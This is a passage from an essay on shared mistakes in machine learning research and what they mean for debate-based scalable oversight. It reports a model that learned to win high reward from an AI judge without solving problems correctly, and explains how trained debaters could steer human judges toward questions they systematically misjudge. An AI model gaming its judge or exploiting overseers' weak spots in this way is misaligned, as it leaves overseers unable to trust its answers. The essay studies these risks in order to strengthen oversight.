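Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW was developed, had a similar history. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba's 2015 paper included a proof that Adam's average loss approaches the best achievable on convex problems, which have no poor local minima where training could get stuck. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first presented in 2018) showed that the proof was wrong.

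The proof assumed that Adam's effective learning rate never rises. This is true of the older optimizer AdaGrad, which divides each step by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. But Adam uses a moving average instead of a sum, so its effective learning rate rises when a large gradient fades from the average.

Reddi and colleagues gave a counterexample with a single parameter, x, between −1 and 1. In every three steps, the slope of the loss is C once and −1 twice, where C is greater than 2. If C is 3, the slopes add up to 1, so x should fall to −1. Plain gradient descent moves x down by three units and then up by two, where a unit is the basic step size. The version of Adam in the example has no momentum and gives its previous average a weight of only 0.1. Once the average has settled into a cycle, Adam moves x down by 1.05 units and then up by 0.76 and 0.97, so x drifts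 up to 1, the worst point in the range.

Those settings are unusual, but Reddi and colleagues proved that a counterexample exists for any constant settings that meet a condition in the original proof. Another paper from 2018, *An improvement of the convergence proof of the ADAM-Optimizer*, reports a failed attempt to prove one of the original lemmas and treats that lemma as a conjecture.

The mistake had little practical effect. Developers kept using Adam and AdamW, and *Convergence of Adam Under Relaxed Assumptions* (2023) later proved that Adam converges under other assumptions. Adam's success may have kept people from checking the false theorem. A reader who knew the older proofs could easily have thought their assumption also held for Adam.

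### Explanations of networks that had learned nothing

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods for making these maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. If a map explains how the trained network recognised a bird, it should change when the weights are randomised, because a network with random weights has learned nothing about birds.

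Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, while those from plain gradients and GradCAM did. The two methods that failed produced pictures much like those from an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a trained network.

People had often judged these maps by eye. An outline of the bird looks like a good explanation because a person would also look at the bird. With two further methods, the bird remained visible after several layers were given random weights, even though the map's pattern of positive and negative values no longer correlated with the original. Someone comparing the pictures by eye could miss that change.

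Guided Backpropagation dates from 2014, and researchers had used it in a system for detecting shadows in ultrasound images. Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi had already shown that some related methods gave similar maps whichever neuron they were supposed to explain. But the 2018 result may not apply to every task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label, and Guided Backpropagation passed the test.

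A similar test later raised doubts about sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside language models. A sparse autoencoder represents the activity in one layer of a model as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. To check whether a feature is meaningful, researchers often have a language model write a description of it, then measure how well that description predicts which words activate the feature.

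In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well for interpretability as those from the trained models.

The autoencoder features from the random copies tended to respond to one word or a few, while those from the trained models became more abstract in later layers. The usual scores missed this difference. The researchers do not conclude that the autoencoders found nothing real in the trained models.

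In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues had also compared trained and random models, and their scores clearly separated the two. But their models had only one layer. Heap and colleagues found a gap in their smallest models too, and it narrowed as the models grew. Researchers had run the right control experiment, but its result did not extend to larger models, much like the 2020 scaling exponent.

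Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept parts of the autoencoder at or near random values, and its interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. They also created artificial data with known features. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth 43 per cent. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

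Many published defences for image classifiers have also failed when other researchers tested them more thoroughly.

### Good work that reviewers rejected

Reviewers have also rejected work that the field later adopted. In 2013, ICLR rejected the first paper on word2vec, a method for representing words as lists of numbers, from its main programme. Ten years later, NeurIPS gave its Test of Time Award to a follow-up paper. In 2014, NeurIPS rejected a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean on distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Developers now routinely use distillation to make cheaper language models.

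Bad luck could explain both rejections, given how often two committees disagreed in the consistency experiments. Or the reviewers may have thought the papers were correct but unimportant. Neither rejection shows that the whole field held a false belief, and both methods soon spread.

The long neglect of neural networks is better evidence of a shared mistake in this direction. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton recalled that most machine learning researchers had abandoned neural networks by the late 1990s. Many expected training to get stuck in poor solutions that no small change could improve, but this turned out to be rarely a problem in large networks. The three had worked on neural networks for decades, so they were not neutral. Other researchers also had good reasons for doubt, because computers were slow and datasets were small.

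The neglect lasted about a decade, longer than the mistaken beliefs about scaling, batch normalisation or Adam. Fields might typically take longer to correct the wrongful rejection of an idea, because few people work on an idea that the field has dismissed. When everyone uses a flawed method, many people have a chance to notice the flaw.

### Could anyone predict the next one?

In most of these cases, people relied on something that seemed to work, but its success was weak evidence for the claim in question. GPT-3 was a major advance even though its developers could have trained a better model with the same compute. Batch normalisation and Adam helped train networks well whether or not the theories behind them were right. Each claim also came with a plausible explanation, and practical use gave people no reason to question it.

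The missing tests often required little work or computing power. The counterexample to Adam's proof fits on one line, and anyone with a trained network can randomise its weights. The five tiny models that Pearce and Song trained could have exposed the problem with embeddings in 2020. Only the comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher required enormous resources.

Prestige may have helped the mistakes spread, since reviewers tend to favor famous authors, but it isn't a way to tell false claims from true ones. OpenAI researchers published the first scaling rule, and researchers at DeepMind, an equally prestigious laboratory, corrected it. Batch normalisation came from Google, and so did the papers that exposed the problems with Adam and saliency maps.

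A missing control experiment is a more promising warning sign, but we can't learn how reliable it is from famous mistakes alone. Suppose that 5 per cent of accepted claims are false, and that 90 per cent of those lack a proper control. If 60 per cent of true claims also lack one, a missing control raises the probability that a claim is false from 5 per cent to only 7 per cent. If only 10 per cent of true claims lack one, the probability rises to 32 per cent. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because nobody has counted how many of the claims that turned out to be right lacked a control.

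The pattern can still suggest what to test. Heap and colleagues borrowed weight randomisation from work on saliency maps and found a problem in a newer tool. But the suspicions it raises are often wrong. Plain gradients passed the test for saliency maps, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that the inconsistent parameter counts made little difference. Another team found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Reassuring results like these rarely become famous, so a list of famous mistakes makes suspicious claims look more likely to be false than they are.

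The gap in the proof is easy to see in hindsight, because we know that Adam's effective learning rate can rise. In 2015, the faulty assumption was one of many in a long argument, and a reader would have had to find it without a hint.

Experts found all of these mistakes, so a field's training and habits don't always hide its errors from every member. But the list can't include mistakes that no expert has noticed, so it doesn't show that fields usually correct themselves within a few years.

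Several of the beliefs had doubters before anyone refuted them, so the experts' errors were correlated but not universal. A larger panel would have been more likely to include someone like Rahimi, but most of its members would still have endorsed the popular explanation. His doubt became useful to others only after an experiment tested it.

To estimate how often fields share such mistakes, researchers would need to test a random sample of widely accepted claims, including those that nobody doubts. McGreivy and Hakim came close when they checked every comparison they could find between machine learning and standard equation solvers. Explanations and proofs would be harder to sample, because papers often state them in passing or too vaguely to test.

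## What oversight built on human judgments would inherit

Nobody knows how many false beliefs machine learning researchers still share. An oversight method that relies on their answers would inherit those beliefs, so its designers need to limit the damage without knowing where the mistakes are. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving (2025) proposes a way to do this for debate, an oversight method he helped invent.

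### People as an oracle

Irving's model has two parts, M and H. M is a procedure that would answer a hard question safely if anyone could run it in full. For example, it might work through every argument and counterargument about whether method A beats method B, and ask a person a small question at the end of each branch. H is the human oracle that answers these small questions. For each question, H gives a probability distribution over possible answers, because a person asked the same question twice may answer differently. M(H) is the result of running M with H's answers.

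Running M in full would take far too many leaf judgments. In a debate, the debaters follow a single branch, and a person judges only the leaf at its end. If both debaters play well, the side that M(H) would have favored wins. Even a perfect debate therefore only reproduces M(H), including any mistakes that come from H.

M can filter out random errors by asking the same question repeatedly. But if a misleading question lowers people's accuracy to 30 per cent, a majority of nine independent answers is right only 10 per cent of the time, and collecting more answers makes a wrong majority more likely. M then has to find the truth by asking different questions, which Irving thinks is a lot to expect of it.

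More recent protocols still depend on judgments at the leaves. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) allows for an oracle that answers partly at random and handles this with repeated independent queries, which remove random errors but not systematic ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has one debater split a problem into subproblems d times over. It proves that the protocol catches a wrong answer to the main question with probability ρ^(−d), where ρ measures how easily changes in the sub-answers overturn the combined answer. With ρ = 2 and d = 5, the probability is 1 in 32. The proof assumes that the oracle agrees with an honest debater at the last step, so it doesn't cover a leaf that people systematically misjudge.

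### Letting a debater overwrite answers

Irving's proposal assumes only that the human judge H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, such as the questions people normally face. It doesn't require anyone to know which questions H gets wrong.

Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute her. An extra rule lets Bob choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches a question in this set, he may replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

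If the assumption holds, the set of questions that people get wrong is small enough for Bob to choose all of it. An honest Bob can therefore correct every human error, so Alice can't exploit one to win with a false claim. But a dishonest Bob can use the same allowance to falsify correct answers. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives errors in any ε-fraction of the answers.

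Bob could defeat most ordinary arguments this way. If Alice's case that A beats B needs ten leaf judgments to all be right, Bob has to overwrite only one. If she adds a second argument with ten more leaves, he can overwrite all twenty, because they are a tiny share of the questions people normally face. Arguments that rest on a large random sample are harder to defeat. If ε is 2 per cent and the correct answer is yes for 90 per cent of questions drawn from μ, Bob can lower that share only to 88 per cent. But if the sample covers just one topic that makes up a tenth of μ, he can use his whole allowance there and change a fifth of the answers.

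Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophy of AI alignment, made a similar point in a comment on Irving's post. He imagined replacing H with an oracle that knows whether any computer program eventually stops. Alice wants to use the oracle to show that one particular program stops. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on that program, so Bob can overwrite all of them, and Alice loses even when she is right. The rule keeps false claims from winning, but it may also block most of the true claims that anyone wants to establish.

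Bob's set of questions is also far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever the debate reaches a leaf, Cliff says whether to reject the human answer and is then reset to his saved state. Testing Cliff on questions drawn from μ shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff would have to work out much of the debate in advance to know which answers to reject, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

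### Steering towards weak spots

The meaning of ε depends on which questions it covers. People might be right on almost all the questions they normally face, but trained debaters may bring them very different ones.

A hypothetical judge gets 20 out of 1,000 ordinary technical questions wrong, an error rate of 2 per cent. Thirty of the questions ask whether a missing comparison matters, and she gets 18 of these wrong but only two of the other 970. If debaters bring her only questions about missing comparisons, she will be wrong on 60 per cent of them. A majority vote among nine such judges would be worse, with the majority wrong 73 per cent of the time if the judges err independently.

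The debaters in this example only need to know which topic is difficult, not which individual answers are wrong. Alice can build an argument whose one false step is about a missing comparison, and Bob can challenge a true step that the judge will probably call false. In general, if no kind of question becomes more than k times as common as normal, the error rate can't exceed kε. Here the share of questions about missing comparisons rises from 3 to 100 per cent, so k is about 33 and the limit is 67 per cent.

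Irving's rule could handle these errors if ε is measured over ordinary questions. Bob's allowance would then just cover the judge's 20 mistakes, so an honest Bob could correct them all. But a dishonest Bob could overwrite the judge's answers to 20 of the 30 questions about missing comparisons, and Alice would struggle to prove anything on that topic. If ε is instead measured over the questions the debaters actually bring, Bob can correct only 2 per cent of the answers, while the judge gets 60 per cent wrong.

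Developers can read the debates to see which questions trained debaters bring, but may not know the distribution of questions that people normally face. Irving points out that a low error rate is still an assumption for either distribution.

### Errors without a direction

A debater can steer judges who have no overall bias by choosing to promote claims that they overrate. In the worked example from the first section, the errors that judges share on individual claims had a variance of 0.30 and averaged zero across claims. Suppose there is no other bias, and a debater can choose which of 100 equally good new methods to promote. If it picks the one that a panel of unlimited size would overrate most, the panel will overrate that method by about 1.4 points on average, almost three times the half-point bias in the original example.

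The same thing happens with yes-or-no answers. Suppose a false conclusion has many possible arguments, each with one false step, and people reliably accept the same 2 per cent of those steps. A debater who can test 35 arguments has an even chance of finding one that people accept. With 200 arguments, the chance is 98 per cent. This search depends on the errors being stable. If people instead accepted each false step at random 2 per cent of the time, no argument would work better than another, and a majority vote of three judges would reduce each argument's success rate to about 0.1 per cent.

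Training can carry out this search without any plan to deceive, because it reinforces whatever the judge approves of. Google DeepMind researchers observed this with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a single model on the judge's rewards, using mathematics problems with known answers so they could check its solutions. The model learned to earn high rewards without solving the problems correctly. Training two models to debate reduced this. Human judges have different weaknesses, but training on their approval would reinforce answers that exploit those weaknesses in the same way.

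Drawing the judges at random after the debaters have written their arguments would stop a debater from preparing for one judge's quirks, which would then act like noise. The debater could still look for mistakes that most of the pool makes.

### Measuring ε

Dai also asked how anyone could set ε. He objected that for many of the most important questions, there are no ground truth answers to compare with people's answers, so no experiment can verify how often people are wrong.

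Irving offered two partial solutions. The first is to put more resources into some of the questions, for example by giving a more expert team more time, and see how often the better answers differ from the usual ones. This requires knowing the distribution of questions, which he concedes is hard. The second, which he admits isn't a great option, is to choose ε by what the protocol can tolerate. Developers would raise ε until the debates stopped making useful progress in some field, such as AI safety research, then lower it slightly.

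The first method would find mistakes caused by haste, which seem to explain many of the errors that conference reviewers miss. It would not reliably find false beliefs that the larger team shares, so the disagreement it measures is closer to a lower bound on ε than an estimate of it. The second method sets how many errors the protocol can tolerate, but provides no evidence that people stay within that limit.

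Developers can measure ε directly where ground truth exists. If people answered 150 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, developers could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate on such questions was below about 2 per cent. They could draw the questions from real debates between trained systems and settle them with proofs or experiments. They would have to repeat the test as training continued, because the systems might start debating different questions. The test also wouldn't cover questions that no proof or experiment can settle, for which oversight most needs human judgment.

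### When the evidence shares a flaw

Even if every leaf judgment is correct, combining them wrongly can produce a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues raise this problem in UK AISI's argument about automating alignment research. They consider AI systems that research whether the next system is safe. People or AI systems then combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't pursuing a hidden goal.

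Results in such an assessment can share a flaw because the AI systems that produced them have the same weights and training data, because the human reviewers have the same biases, or because the studies depend on the same methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide some evidence of safety but all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. A reader who treats the papers as independent will be overconfident, even if each paper states its uncertainty correctly.

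A shared flaw can make agreement among papers much weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose each paper has a 90 per cent chance of being reassuring if a new system is safe and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. A reader starts with even odds and sees ten reassuring papers. If the papers are independent, the odds that the system is safe are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to one. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten depend on a faulty method that gives reassuring results whether or not the system is safe. The odds fall to about four to one, which leaves a probability of about 19 per cent that the system is unsafe.

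Ten more reassuring papers that used the same method would raise that probability to 32 per cent. A sound method would have raised a false alarm in about two of the twenty papers, so the absence of any alarms suggests that the method can't detect anything. The additional papers should therefore make a reader less confident, though she would become more confident if she only counted favorable papers.

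Debate doesn't solve this, because most protocols break a claim into steps that follow logically from one another, whereas a safety assessment needs probabilities. The person combining those probabilities has to know how they are related, and can wrongly judge two answers to be independent even when both are correct.

Besides the effects of training on human approval, Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI systems may make mistakes unlike those of human researchers, which reviewers have little practice in spotting. They also worry that AI systems may produce far more research for reviewers to read. Replacing human reviewers with AI systems could make the reviewers' errors more strongly correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of AI judges built from the same small Qwen3 model, and finds that mixing models from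 different families doesn't make the errors independent.

Human researchers share biases too, but their fields still make progress, usually because later experiments expose the mistakes, as Chinchilla did with the 2020 scaling rule. Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes in alignment research may not be exposed in time, because developers could rely on a mistaken safety assessment and deploy a dangerous system. They explain how this could happen but do not measure how strongly alignment researchers' errors are correlated.

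### People checking an AI's answers

Several experiments have tested how well people judge AI answers in fields they don't know. For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave a probability for each answer, then saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, a 2023 model. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final probability. Half also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

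GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Participants with the suggestions were right on 73 per cent and those without on 74 per cent, so neither group did better than someone who always agreed with the model would have. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, domain experts later judged only 39 per cent of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

Research also made participants more confident in the model's answer on average, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. That can be a good reason to become more confident in a single case, but confidence shouldn't rise on average across wrong answers. For example, if research turns up a contradiction for 40 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones, finding a contradiction should divide the odds that the model is right by eight, and finding none should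 multiply them by about 1.6. Across wrong answers, the average natural log of these odds should therefore fall by about 0.56.

In the experiment, this average rose. Participants seem to have given too much weight to the absence of a contradiction, as one would expect from confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. The evidence is limited because GPT-4 got only 12 questions wrong, and those may have been unusually misleading. Participants moved less towards the model's wrong answers than towards its right ones, so they did notice some difference between them.

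Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an earlier success. Samuel Bowman and colleagues had reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that people who could talk to an AI model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On general-knowledge questions, conversations that led to correct answers averaged 4.5 human messages, compared with 5.6 for those that led to wrong answers. People who sent no messages were the most accurate. Harder questions could have caused both the longer conversations and the mistakes, but Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

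Such a strategy can look like successful oversight. If a person knows 40 per cent of the answers and the model is right on 70 per cent of the others, together they get 82 per cent right. But the advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people could chat with an older model that was right 75 per cent of the time by itself. They were right 69 per cent of the time, or 73 per cent if they also read the model's arguments for both answers.

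### Debates with human judges

The first human debate experiments exposed weaknesses in the method. UK AISI recounts that in OpenAI's 2020 trials, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or building arguments whose flaws were hard to find. In two 2022 experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about long texts.

Debate did better when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judges could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and may be wrong. Akbir Khan and colleagues used the same kind of task in 2024 with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who saw only the question and the possible answers.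 These results suggest that debate can bring out hidden facts, but a judge of a machine learning paper often has the relevant text already and has to decide whether its reasoning is sound.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can overcome false beliefs. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and recruited 507 people without relevant expertise. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Participants chose which of two specific statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

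| Method | Right before | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
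| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Only the gain from debate in the second row and the gains from the two voting methods were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from the debate and discussion data rather than collecting them from separate participants.

The gain from debate is hard to interpret because those judges began below 50 per cent accuracy, the level expected from guessing. If the debates had only confused them into choosing at random, their accuracy would still have risen to 50 per cent, and that rise would be just over half of the observed gain. The percentages imply 92 judges, so the 95 per cent interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47 to 67 per cent and includes chance. Their nine-point lead over the consultancy group has an interval from about −6 to 24 points. Other groups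 in the table also did better after reading debates, which makes a real benefit more likely, but its size remains uncertain.

Majority votes were only slightly more accurate than individual judgments. Across the debate and discussion groups, single judges were right about 61 per cent of the time after the debate, and majority votes were right 62.5 per cent of the time. If three judges with that individual accuracy erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 67 per cent of the time. There were too few groups to tell whether shared errors caused the shortfall.

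Judges' confidence was more useful. Those who reported at least 85 per cent confidence after the debate were right 75 per cent of the time. They made up 28 per cent of the sample. A protocol could accept their answers and send the other questions elsewhere, but one in four of the accepted answers would still be wrong. Some of the scoring may also be mistaken, because no domain experts checked the statements.

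Debates with AI judges have given mixed results. Carro and colleagues found that debate made some models more accurate and others less accurate. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that debate helped on code and logic problems when the judge was above a certain level of ability. These results don't show how well a human expert would judge.

None of these experiments had machine learning researchers judge claims from machine learning research. Most of them deliberately used non-experts as judges so that experts could supply the correct answers. Testing expert judges requires another source of correct answers, such as planted errors or new experiments. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI training depends on human judgments at every stage, but that the cognitive and social properties of those judgments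 remain "strikingly under-examined".

### Would an opponent find the mistakes that reviewers miss?

Debate might help human judges catch errors that peer reviewers miss, because it gives one side a reason to point out and explain the other's mistakes. At most a few of the 79 reviewers in Shah's experiment noticed the planted error, but none of them had an opponent pointing to it. In the audit by Bianchi and colleagues, experts could usually recognise a published mistake once a checker had shown them the line and explained the problem.

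The judge must also resist false objections, because a dishonest opponent will attack correct steps too. Suppose each expert accepts 85 per cent of valid objections and 20 per cent of invalid ones. If their errors are independent, the majority of five experts accepts 97 per cent of the valid objections and only 6 per cent of the invalid ones. This would be much better than ordinary reviewing, but nobody has measured the individual acceptance rates for expert judges in a debate about machine learning. The experts in the audit did reject 17 per cent of the checker's objections, but the checker wasn't trying to deceive them.

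Suppose that for a tenth of flaws, most experts believe the false step so firmly that only 20 per cent accept a valid objection to it. A majority vote of five judges then catches 88 per cent of all flaws, and adding more judges cannot raise that above 90 per cent. Those rates might be acceptable if flaws arrived at random, but a debater trained to win would learn to use the flaws in that tenth.

Some false beliefs would be easier to correct. Short counterexamples refute both the false claim about positive semidefinite matrices and the convergence proof for Adam, and an expert can check them quickly. An opponent could correct some errors that the whole field shares if it found a short demonstration that experts can check. It could also point out fabricated references, figures that contradict a table, and bugs in released code.

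Missing experiments are harder to handle. An opponent can tell the judge that the authors barely tuned the baseline, which reviewers often overlook. But the judge then has to predict whether better tuning would change the result, and only running the experiment can settle that reliably. NLP researchers did no better than chance at predicting which of two methods would score higher.

Some biases need other remedies. Conferences can hide authors' names and earlier rejections from reviewers, and a debate can limit the length of each turn so that debaters gain nothing by padding. Experts might be less overoptimistic about AI-generated research ideas if an opponent listed the missing baselines and computing costs that reviewers had overlooked. But if an opponent raises serious-sounding problems with every idea, experts may become too pessimistic about good ones.

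In a debate, the opponent also has to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol for arguments so complicated that neither debater can locate the faulty step, but according to UK AISI's research agenda, nobody has tested it with people. Both debaters may also have learned the same mistaken belief from the field's papers. In 2021, two AI systems trained on the published literature could have debated how to allocate computing power for a language model and both assumed that the 2020 scaling rule was correct. Neither would have had a reason to question the rule, so the human judge would not have seen it challenged.
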